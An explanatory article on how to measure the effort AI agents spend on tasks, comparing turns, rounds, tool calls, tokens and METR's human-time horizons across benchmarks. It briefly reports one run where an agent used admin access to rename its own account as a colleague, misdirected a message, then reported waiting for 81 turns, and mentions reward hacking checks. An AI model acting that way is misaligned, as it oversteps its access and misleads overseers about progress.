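# Turns, tool calls and tokens: how to measure the effort an AI agent spends on a task

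## What can be counted when an AI agent works on a task?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a search engine, a browser or a file editor. People use agents to fix bugs, look things up, analyse data and run experiments, and one request can take an agent anywhere from a few seconds to days. People who pay for this work, or test how well agents do it, eventually want to know how much effort a task took. They can count model calls, tool calls, the amount of text read and written, elapsed time or money spent. One run can easily take more effort than another by one of these measures and less by a different one.

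### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The rest of the agent is the harness, the software around the model that sends it text, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop. The two work together like this:

1. A user sends a request. The harness combines it with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The combined text is the first prompt.
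2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model writes a reply, which may contain one or more tool calls. A tool call is a request to run a tool on particular inputs, such as opening a certain file or running the tests.
3. The harness runs the tools and collects whatever they return, for example the contents of the file or an error message.
4. The harness adds the reply and the results to the end of the text and sends all of it to the model again. The model has no memory of the previous call beyond what is in this text.
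5. The loop goes on until the model writes a reply with no tool call in it, which the harness takes as the final answer, or until the run reaches its budget, a limit in tokens, rounds, time or money.

A round is one model call plus the execution of any tool calls it produces. Many sources call this a turn or a step. A user turn is everything the agent does between one human message and the next, and may include hundreds of rounds. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to end.

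Runs also stop for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned a public collection of failed runs, including 58 from one hand-built system. In 26 of those 58, a content filter at the model's provider shut down the agent in charge, and the harness then output a final answer that no agent had written. The length of such a run depends on when the filter stopped the agent and hardly at all on the task.

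Wang and colleagues define an agent as the model and the harness together. This definition is useful for measurement because changing the harness can change the results even when the model stays the same. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, saw this when it moved its tests to new software in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models on the old and new setups. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old one, though the effect was fairly small.

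### One run, six counts

In an invented example with round numbers, a user asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent looks at the failing test, searches the code, edits a file, runs the tests again, and repeats steps like these until the tests pass. This takes 20 model calls. The model sometimes calls more than one tool at once, for example to read two files, so there are 24 tool calls. The first prompt has 5,000 tokens (the units of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes). Each round adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500.

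| Unit | What it counts | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| User turns | Human messages, each with all the work that follows it | 1 |
| Rounds | Model calls, each with its tool calls | 20 |
| Tool calls | Requests to run a tool | 24 |
| Tokens written | Text the model produced | 10,000 |
| Tokens processed | All input and output over all model calls, including text the model read again | 490,000 |
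| Largest context | The most tokens in front of the model at any one call | 43,000 |

The size of this run can correctly be given as 1, 20 or 490,000, depending on what is counted. User turns are useful for finding out how often a person had to step in, and the largest context for judging whether the agent might run out of room for text. The model processes far more tokens than it writes because it rereads the whole history at every call, in step 4 of the loop.

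The run also takes time and costs money, but the table leaves these out because they depend on more than the run. The same 20 rounds go faster on a provider with faster machines and cost less after a price cut. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of its results and methods, does not report exactly how long agents take, because the time varies so much with the provider and the setup.

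Wang and colleagues also suggest counting sessions, participating agents, and changes the agents make in the outside world. They conclude that no single step count can define a long task. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) challenge agents in different ways. Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, produces runs of simple decisions that total more than 20 million tokens. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, instead sets a time limit of up to eight hours.

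### Difficulty, required effort and effort spent

If an agent takes 100 rounds on a task, that count measures effort spent, which is how much that agent used in that run. It doesn't show that the task was difficult or required much effort. A task's difficulty is how often agents fail it, and its required effort is the least effort, in any unit, that is enough to do it.

Tasks that require more effort are often more difficult, since a longer task has more places to go wrong, but this isn't always so. Changing a date by hand in 300 separate files requires many edits, though a competent agent will rarely get one wrong. If required effort is measured by the length of the shortest solution, a mathematical puzzle with a three-line solution requires very little, even if almost no agent finds that solution.

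Effort spent is an even worse guide, because failing takes effort too. Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which repeated failures turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The same paper describes a real run, from a simulated software company, that went further off course.

The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company chat for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. This is a short task that needs a message, a reply and a few commands. The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 agent actions, and the agent had not copied the repository.

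This short task looks several times bigger than the invented bug fix if we count actions, but very small if we count changes to the outside world. The agent made only two such changes, renaming the account and misdirecting the message, and they caused the damage.

A successful run gives an upper bound on the effort a task requires. If an agent succeeds in 20 rounds, then 20 rounds are enough, though another agent might need only six. A failed run gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the agent may have got stuck, as in the case above, or stopped early with a confident wrong answer. More runs can lower the upper bound, but finding a lower bound requires analysing the task itself, for instance its work (how many operations it needs) and its depth (how many rounds must happen one after another).

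### Human time as the yardstick

The established way to avoid these problems is to measure a task's size by how long it takes people, not agents. METR's time horizon uses this approach. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR starts with a set of tasks (228 in the January 2026 version), mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and comes with a program that scores the result. METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. There are usually about four human attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR computes the geometric mean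 of the successful attempts' times, an average that suits quantities spread over a wide range. If one success took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For the 29% of tasks with no usable measurement, METR uses a value supplied by an expert.

METR then runs each agent six times on every task, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the agent gets the score without really doing the task. METR also checks whether the token budget was large enough.

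The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. Let $p_j(t)$ be the probability that agent $j$ succeeds at a task that takes people time $t$. METR's original model is a logistic curve in the logarithm of $t$, which amounts to

$$\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \left(\frac{h_j}{t}\right)^{k_j} .$$

The left side is the odds of success. The number $h_j$ is the time horizon. On a task of that length the right side is 1, so the agent succeeds half the time. The number $k_j$ sets how fast the odds fall on longer tasks. Each doubling of the human time divides the odds by $2^{k_j}$.

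For example, suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles (so $k_j$ is 1). Its odds are 1 to 2 on two-hour tasks, a success rate of 33%, and 1 to 4 on four-hour tasks, or 20%. An 80% success rate needs odds of 4 to 1, which the agent reaches only when tasks are as short as 15 minutes. Its horizon is therefore one hour if a 50% success rate is enough, but 15 minutes if 80% is required.

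METR says the hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take humans, although people often read them as how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. METR also treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel.

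### Where the horizon stands, and why it is getting harder to measure

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In January 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 320 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, uses a larger set of tasks, some of them far longer than the originals. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with roughly every seven months in METR's first analysis, which covered 2019 to 2025.

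METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, few remain to show the task length at which its success rate falls to half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this affected the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

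Longer tasks solve that problem but make it harder to time people on them. A 40-hour task takes a skilled engineer a full working week, so four attempts require 160 hours of expensive labour for a single data point, and failed attempts add nothing to the average. It is also hard to find people who will do long software tasks without AI help, because they no longer normally work that way. If they do use AI, the result no longer measures how long the task takes a human alone.

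So most of the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. In January 2026 METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but it had measured human times for only 5 of them, down from 6. Human times in the November set are also mostly estimates, as Faisal reported.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, probably because the people who would have needed longest are also the most likely to fail, so an average over successes makes tasks look shorter than they are.

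METR's times are probably also biased in the other direction. METR thinks they overstate how long an expert would take, because the people it hires lack the background that someone in the job would have. A task that METR lists as two hours would take a new hire or a freelancer that long. It is unclear whether the two errors come close to cancelling out.

### What a good unit has to do

Human time has these troubles and is still the unit to beat. What would a better one look like?

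A measure of effort should be available, preferably before any AI can do the task, so that one can forecast when an AI will. The time a human needs can be measured in advance for short tasks, but this becomes harder as tasks get longer. Turns, tool calls and tokens are easy to count from a log file, however long the run, but only after an agent has attempted the task.

A measure of effort should be easy to interpret. Most people can picture three days of an engineer's work, but forty million tokens means very little to anyone who doesn't work with token counts.

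The measure should follow a trend steady enough to extrapolate. Human time has met this standard fairly well, although the results depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set and software, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

It should be sufficient to explain difficulty, or close to it. If $D$ is a task's difficulty and $x$ its size in the proposed unit, then

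$$D = f(x) + \varepsilon$$

for some function $f$, with a small remainder $\varepsilon$. Units can be easy to measure and still fail badly on this point. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of real freelance programming jobs, each with the sum that the client paid. The sum turned out to be only weakly related to how hard the job was for AI.

Human time is a better measure, but it still leaves much of the variation in agents' success unexplained, so a test's result depends partly on which two-hour tasks it includes. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length separates the tasks it always solves from those it never does.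 Messiness is one possible factor, since METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's own tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

The shape of $f$ matters too. Nguyen and Fithian estimated it from the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes them a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

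Finally, the unit should be comparable across models. Human time is almost automatically comparable, because it measures how long a person takes to do the task, which stays the same whichever model attempts it. Counts of an agent's own activity can differ between models even when they do the same work. For example, one agent may open four files in a single round while another takes four rounds to open the same files.

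## What counts as one turn?

People use the word "turn" in several ways, and on a long run the resulting counts can differ a hundredfold. Some would say that an agent took a single turn if no human spoke while it worked, whether it opened four files in one round or in four.

### The rival definitions

Anthropic offers the loop behind its coding agent, Claude Code, as a toolkit for other developers. The toolkit's documentation defines a turn as "one pass through the loop". In its example, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally writes a sentence reporting that they pass. Anthropic counts four turns. The example has five tool calls because Claude requests both file reads in one turn and both the edit and the second test run in another.

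OpenAI uses "turn" both for a single round and for a whole run, which covers every model call up to the final answer. Its toolkit has a setting called max_turns that limits how long an agent can continue, and for this setting a turn is "one AI invocation (including any tool calls that might occur)", which is one round. But *Running agents*, OpenAI's guide to the same toolkit, says "One SDK run is one application-level turn".

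For agents hosted on its own servers, OpenAI defines a turn as "one cycle of work within a session". A message starts a new turn if the agent is idle, but only steers the current turn if the agent is working. Three corrections sent while the agent works don't add any turns, so there can be fewer user turns than human messages.

Other toolkits mostly use "turn" to mean a round. In GitHub's *The agent loop*, a guide to the software that runs its Copilot agent, each pass of the loop is exactly one model call. *maxIterations*, a reference page for TanStack's toolkit, specifies that the limit of that name counts "model turns (iterations), not tool calls". In ordinary conversation, a turn is whatever one speaker says before the other replies, so a question and its answer make two turns.

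| What counts as a turn | Who counts this way | Turns in Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| All the work that follows a human message | Anthropic in its studies of usage, OpenAI for hosted agents | 1 |
| One message by either side | Ordinary conversation | 2 |
| One model call with its tool calls | The toolkits of Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and TanStack | 4 |

Counting messages in a log gives another number. Anthropic's toolkit issues a separate message for each tool call and one for the final text, so the model in the example produces six. The toolkit also labels tool results as user messages. A program that counts user messages to measure how often a person stepped in will get a count of several here, although the person wrote only once.

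"Step" is an ambiguous replacement for "turn". It usually means a round, but the news site The Decoder used "work step" for everything the agent does between human messages in a report on Claude Code.

### What a turn limit limits

The differences matter most when a limit ends a run. Anthropic has described its own limit in two ways in its documentation. In one version, a developer has to allow one turn for each model call with tools, plus one for the final reply. In another, Anthropic wrote that the limit "counts tool-use turns only". Suppose a developer sets the limit to three for the example above. Under the second wording, Claude fixes the tests and reports back. Under the first, Claude fixes the tests, but the run ends with an error before the final reply, and a careless evaluator could record it as a failure.

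A turn limit may also apply to only part of an agent's work. If a run in Anthropic's toolkit reaches the limit while another user message is waiting, the count restarts from zero for that message, although a spending limit carries over. Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent*, part of the reference for another toolkit, describes limits that also apply to each invocation separately. With a limit of 50, an agent that receives four messages one after another can take 200 rounds.

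### How long Claude Code works between messages

User turns are easy to time if one company controls the whole product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with its models. Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests from outside customers' agents belong to the same run, so it looked at those agents' tool calls individually. In Claude Code, it could follow entire sessions, so it timed each turn from when Claude began working until Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

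The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. It had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

After mid-January the figure fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the total number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from hobby projects over the holidays to more narrowly defined work. If so, the figure can move by several minutes without any change in what the agent can do.

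Anthropic also notes that the rise was smooth across model releases. If better models had been the only cause, each release should have brought a jump. But Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, describes a rebound in the same measure with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so models may have contributed more than the smooth rise would indicate. Anthropic can see only the net result of several influences, some of which work in opposite directions. A more capable model, or an agent that hands parts of the job to subagents (further agents working alongside it), can finish the same work sooner, while people who attempt more ambitious tasks make turns longer.

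Anthropic says these minutes are not directly comparable to METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which it gives as nearly five hours. The five hours are how long the tasks take humans, whereas the minutes are how long the agent ran, which also depends on the speed of the model and of the user's computer. METR's agents also work without interruption on tasks with no real-world consequences, while in Claude Code, Claude stops to ask for feedback and users interrupt it.

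Anthropic nevertheless concludes that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. The two figures do very little to support this. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, close to the 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes at the time of Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic's data on its own staff are more relevant. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention evidently didn't make results worse, though newer models also came out in those months.

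The length of a user turn is also a poor guide to difficulty because hard tasks get interrupted more often. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and each question ends a turn. One hard task can therefore show up as five short turns, while an easier task that nobody interrupts shows up as a single long one. Some stops have little to do with the work itself. In 12% of the cases where Claude stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials or access.

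### What happens inside a user turn

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) counts the agent's actions in each turn but gives no newer durations. It covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four user turns. The agent took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100.

The number of actions varied with the person who wrote the prompt. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, from novice to expert. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Part of this gap arises because experts tend to bring different work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with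 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more actions from novice to expert, compared with a more than twofold difference in the raw numbers.

The number of actions per turn also varies with who makes the decisions. Claude took about eight when the user made nearly all the choices about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made nearly all the choices about what to do.

The study leaves out sessions in which no person interacts with the agent, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use. Even when a person is present, a single turn can involve a great deal of work. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by a developer who writes as rulestack, describes one prompt that kept a group of agents busy for 23 hours. That counts as one user turn, and so does a prompt that gets a 45-second reply.

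### When the request arrives in pieces

More user turns can also make a task harder. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that can be fully described in one message, such as writing a function or solving an arithmetic word problem, and split each instruction into pieces. A simulated user gave the general aim first, then at most one more piece per message. Across six kinds of task and 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once.

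The task was the same in both cases, and the model had the same information by the end. As a control, the researchers also listed all the pieces in one message. The models then did almost as well as with the original wording, so the rewording can't explain most of the drop.

Reliability suffered most. When a model tried the same task many times, its best attempts got only a little worse, but the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled. Models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, produce a full answer too early, and keep that answer even when later messages showed that the assumptions were wrong.

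The experiment used models from 2025 and earlier, so the 39% shouldn't be read as an estimate for today's models. Unlike those models, an agent can often find a missing detail by opening a file. But in real use, requests do arrive in pieces. In Anthropic's February study, 32% of people's interruptions of Claude Code were to supply missing technical context or a correction. If a session has many user turns, the task may have needed a lot of steering, or the steering may have led the agent astray, and the count doesn't show which.

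### Why rounds are not equal

The number of rounds depends little on how often the person speaks, but it still depends on how much the agent does in each round. To change the date in the 300 files mentioned earlier, an agent can make one edit per round and need 300 rounds, or get the same result in one round by writing and running a short script that changes every file.

The harness determines which of these options the agent has. An agent with a command line can write the script, but one with only a tool that edits one file at a time has to make 300 calls. In that case, the number of rounds depends on whether the harness accepts several calls at once. TanStack warns developers that a single iteration can contain many parallel tool calls and recommends a different mechanism for limiting them.

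A single round can cover even more work when an agent uses subagents. In Anthropic's toolkit, a main agent can hand a subtask to a subagent and get back only its final response. One round of the main agent can therefore contain the subagent's whole run, with dozens of rounds of its own. A researcher who counts only the main agent's rounds would miss most of the delegated work.

Agents also differ in how often they do things one at a time. An agent may read two unrelated files in successive rounds, so the number of rounds tends to overstate a task's depth.

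### Do agents fail more on tasks that take more rounds?

Rounds could still be useful as a rough measure of difficulty if agents reliably failed more often on tasks that took more rounds. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports relevant results from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks involving 32 applications. In one task, the agent has to collect students' homework from email, run each student's program and enter a grade in the course software. A script then checks whether the final result is correct.

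Li and colleagues use rounds as a proxy for complexity when they compare benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 took 26.8 rounds per task on Toolathlon, against 18.5 on a similar benchmark called MCPMark and 3.8 on an older test of tool use. Using the same model throughout makes the comparison fairer, and a gap as wide as the one between 3.8 and 26.8 rounds probably reflects bigger tasks.

They then looked for the same relation within their own benchmark. They ran 17 model configurations three times each, with a limit of 100 rounds, and averaged the number of rounds each task took across all the models. They sorted the tasks by this average into three groups of 36, named Easy, Medium and Hard.

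Success rates were generally lower in the groups with more rounds, but the Medium and Hard groups did not differ significantly in difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the two highest scorers, did better on the Hard tasks than on the Medium ones. That could be chance, since each task in a group of 36 is worth almost three percentage points. The lack of a clear difference between the two groups is stronger evidence that rounds don't track difficulty closely, because otherwise the longest third of the tasks should have stood out.

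Li and colleagues suggest that the number of steps only partly explains the difficulty. Models may also fail because they end a task before they have looked at enough of the available information.

If that is right, the grouping itself is distorted, because the more often models quit a task early, the lower its average number of rounds. Suppose a task takes 40 rounds to do properly and half the models give up after five. The average is then 22.5, so the task is grouped with shorter ones even though half the models failed it.

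The same problem appears in comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the fewest rounds, 8.3 per task, and succeeded on only 3.7% of attempts. Li and colleagues observed that the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes overlooked requirements or stopped too early. At the high end, Qwen3 Coder used 28.5 rounds and succeeded 14.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 both averaged 20.2 rounds, but Claude's success rate was 38.6% and Grok's was 18.5%.

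A count of rounds can also miss effort spent on thinking. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its normal setting and at one that makes it reason more before it acts. It averaged 18.7 rounds at one setting and 19.0 at the other.

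## What counts as one tool call or action?

An agent that opens four files makes four tool calls whether it groups them into one round or spreads them over several, so counting calls avoids one problem with counting rounds. Tool calls also seem a natural unit because a model can affect the world only through them, and each is a separate act, such as opening a file or sending an email. The harness usually records them anyway. But one call can do far more than another, depending largely on which tools the developer has provided.

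### The same job with three sets of tools

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) gives the example of an agent checking which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budget for the quarter. The agent needs the list of members, each person's expenses, and the budget limit for each level of seniority. Suppose there are four levels.

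With a separate tool for each kind of data, the agent makes one call for the list, 20 for the expenses and four for the limits, or 25 in all. If it can call these tools from code, it can write one script that makes the same 25 calls, adds up the expenses and prints the names of the people who overspent. If it has only a browser, it might need four actions per person (click the name, choose the quarter, scroll to the total, go back) and five more to open the team list and find the limits, for a total of 85.

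| Tools | Calls the model writes | Calls made inside a script | Rounds, including the final reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tools | 25 | 0 | 3 to 26 |
| Tools called from code | 1 | 25 | 2 |
| Browser, one action at a time | 85 | 0 | 86 |

The job and the answer are the same in each case. Even the script alone can count as 1, 25 or 26 calls, depending on whether one counts the script, the calls inside it, or both.

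Calls can differ in size even when the tools stay the same. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 long web-browsing tasks. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to enter five details for each of ten knee surgeons into a spreadsheet. It wrote a short program that put the whole table on the clipboard and pasted it all at once. An agent that typed into one cell at a time would have needed at least 50 actions.

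### What changes when agents call tools from code

Anthropic first described calling tools from code earlier in November 2025, using the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. If the model calls the tools directly, the transcript passes through it twice, first as the result of one call and then as the input to the next, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. With code, the transcript goes straight from one tool to the other, and the agent loads descriptions of only the tools it needs. Anthropic says this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, but these figures are an illustration, not a benchmark result.

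Its measured saving is smaller: average use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. Anthropic doesn't report a measured change in the number of calls. It calculates that a script with 20 or more tool calls eliminates at least 19 model calls, but the script may still make as many tool calls as before.

Using fewer tokens doesn't always lower the cost, either. According to a third-party page on Mintlify, a later Anthropic feature that filters web results in code reduced input tokens by 24% on average, but it may cost slightly more with Claude Opus 4.6 because that model writes more complex filtering code.

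Turn counts need careful comparison when a turn is defined differently for each agent. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compares an agent that calls tools directly with one that writes scripts. For the first agent, a turn is one tool call and the reasoning that follows it. For the second, a turn is a whole script, however many tools it uses. Some reduction in turns therefore results from the definition.

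Models also differ in how well they write such scripts. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models called the right tools with the right inputs on 309 tasks. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts as with direct calls. The other three, all older OpenAI models, scored about 20 to 27 percentage points lower with scripts because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, which made the scripts crash.

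Tool descriptions also matter, because an agent that has to guess what form a tool's results will take may need several attempts at a script that another agent gets right the first time. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found that stating the form changed the success of scripts by up to 40 points for some agents but made no such difference for others.

### Several calls at once

In the travel example, an agent with separate tools can fetch the team list and then make the other 24 calls at the same time. The total of 25 calls is useful for estimating the load on the company's systems but gives little idea of how long the job takes. The number of rounds is closer to the task's depth.

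Patel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5, when calling tools directly, began to leave out calls if a task needed more than about 70 at once. With a script, it made all 100 calls in their largest test. A lower count for direct calls would be a sign of missing work, not efficiency.

Batching several actions into one step can reverse a comparison between models. *Odysseys* counts each model call as one step. On average, GPT-5.4 took fewer steps per task than Claude Opus 4.6 (64.4 versus 81.3) but more actions (roughly 130 versus about 81). GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per step, and once took 24 in a single step, while Opus always took exactly one.

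Jang and colleagues regard GPT-5.4's batching of actions as an advantage because it saves time waiting for the model. For example, GPT-5.4 would type a search and press enter without looking at the screen in between. Counting steps therefore makes sense when waiting time matters, but it doesn't show how many actions the agent took.

### Failed and repeated calls

Agents also make calls that achieve nothing. In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 19 agents on 557 tasks in simulated versions of phone apps such as WhatsApp and Spotify, with a limit of 50 steps per run. Of the 2,036 runs that reached this limit, fewer than 1% succeeded. In 83% of the runs that reached it, the agent took the same action at least three times in a row, and in 66% it did so at least five times in a row.

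Feng and colleagues don't treat every repeat as a loop, because some are legitimate, such as swiping several times to scroll down a long list. But a run of mostly futile taps can have a higher count than a successful run on a bigger task. Coding agents can also inflate their counts by repeatedly opening the same file.

These calls count toward the effort spent but not the effort required, and a log can miss some of them. If the harness automatically retries a failed call, the failure may never reach the model, and a log of the model's requests will show one call even if the outside system received three.

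### Work handed to other agents

Suppose the main agent in the travel example fetches the team list and then gives five people to each of four subagents. Each subagent fetches five sets of expenses. It also fetches all four budget limits, because it has no access to what the others have fetched.

The main agent's log now contains five calls, one for the list and four to start the subagents. All the agents together make 41 calls, compared with 25 for a single agent. The extra 16 are the four handovers and 12 duplicate requests for budget limits. The job could still finish sooner because the subagents work at the same time. One number can't describe both effects, which is a reason to report both the total calls across all agents and the number of agents.

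Messages between agents complicate the count further. One system in Wang and colleagues' study has an orchestrator that directs a web-browsing agent, a file-reading agent and others. Wang and colleagues number each message in the system's logs as a step, so an instruction to look something up counts as much as the browsing agent's report of doing it. A system whose agents exchange more messages will therefore have more steps, even if it does no more of the task.

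### ARC-AGI-3, where the game defines the action

An action count is more meaningful when every agent has to use the same small set of actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which the agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Only commands that affect the state of the game count as actions, so the agent can use tools, reason or retry internally without adding to the count.

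ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the agent's actions with those of people playing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for level $\ell$ is $h_\ell$ actions and the agent completes it in $a_\ell$, the level score is

$$s_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right).$$

An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.01. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game is an average in which later levels have more weight, in proportion to their number:

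$$G = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell}{\sum_\ell \ell}.$$

An agent that completes the first four levels of a five-level game in as many actions as the baseline scores $(1+2+3+4)/15$, or 67%. If it takes twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores 17%. ARC Prize also caps the game score according to which levels the agent finished, so high efficiency on the first four can't make up for not finishing the fifth. The total score is the average over all games.

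The score also depends on the human baseline. The Decoder reported that at launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize now uses the median player, or the slower of the middle two if the number of players is even. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 14, an agent that took 20 would have scored 25% under the old rule and would score 49% under the new one.

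Scores have risen quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Many smaller models still score near the bottom, such as Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%.

This scale leaves little room to compare the top models because it caps the score for each level at 1.15. An agent that takes half as many actions as the human baseline gets 1.15 on that level, instead of the 4 it would score without the cap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

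### The harness still matters

Even with a fixed definition of an action, the harness still affects an agent's score. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It reached 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

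An agent can also do work that isn't counted. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had agents write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the real game, and plan their moves inside the program. An agent can try thousands of moves in its own copy of the game without any of them counting as actions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the official harness.

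When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues also reran it with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Actions in the discarded attempts therefore didn't count against the score.

ARC Prize wants to know how much experience of an unfamiliar environment an agent needs, so it makes sense not to count thinking. But the measure would be a poor one for total effort. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

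### Do agents fail more on tasks that take people more actions?

*AppSim-Bench* has agents use basic actions such as taps, swipes and typing. It also records how many steps a person needs for each task. That number stays the same however badly an agent does, so it is better than the agent's own round count for testing whether longer tasks are harder.

| Success rate | Up to 5 human steps | 6 to 10 | 11 or more |
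|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 54.3% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 52.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 31.4% | 14.1% |

All 19 agents did worse in each longer group. On Toolathlon, where the groups were based on the rounds agents took, the middle and longest groups didn't differ significantly.

The limit of 50 steps probably explains some of the decline, since an agent on a long task is more likely to run out of steps. But Gemini 3 Pro reached the limit in only 14 runs. Even if all 14 were on the longest tasks and would have succeeded with more steps, its success rate on those tasks would have been about 44%, still well below the 53% in the middle group.

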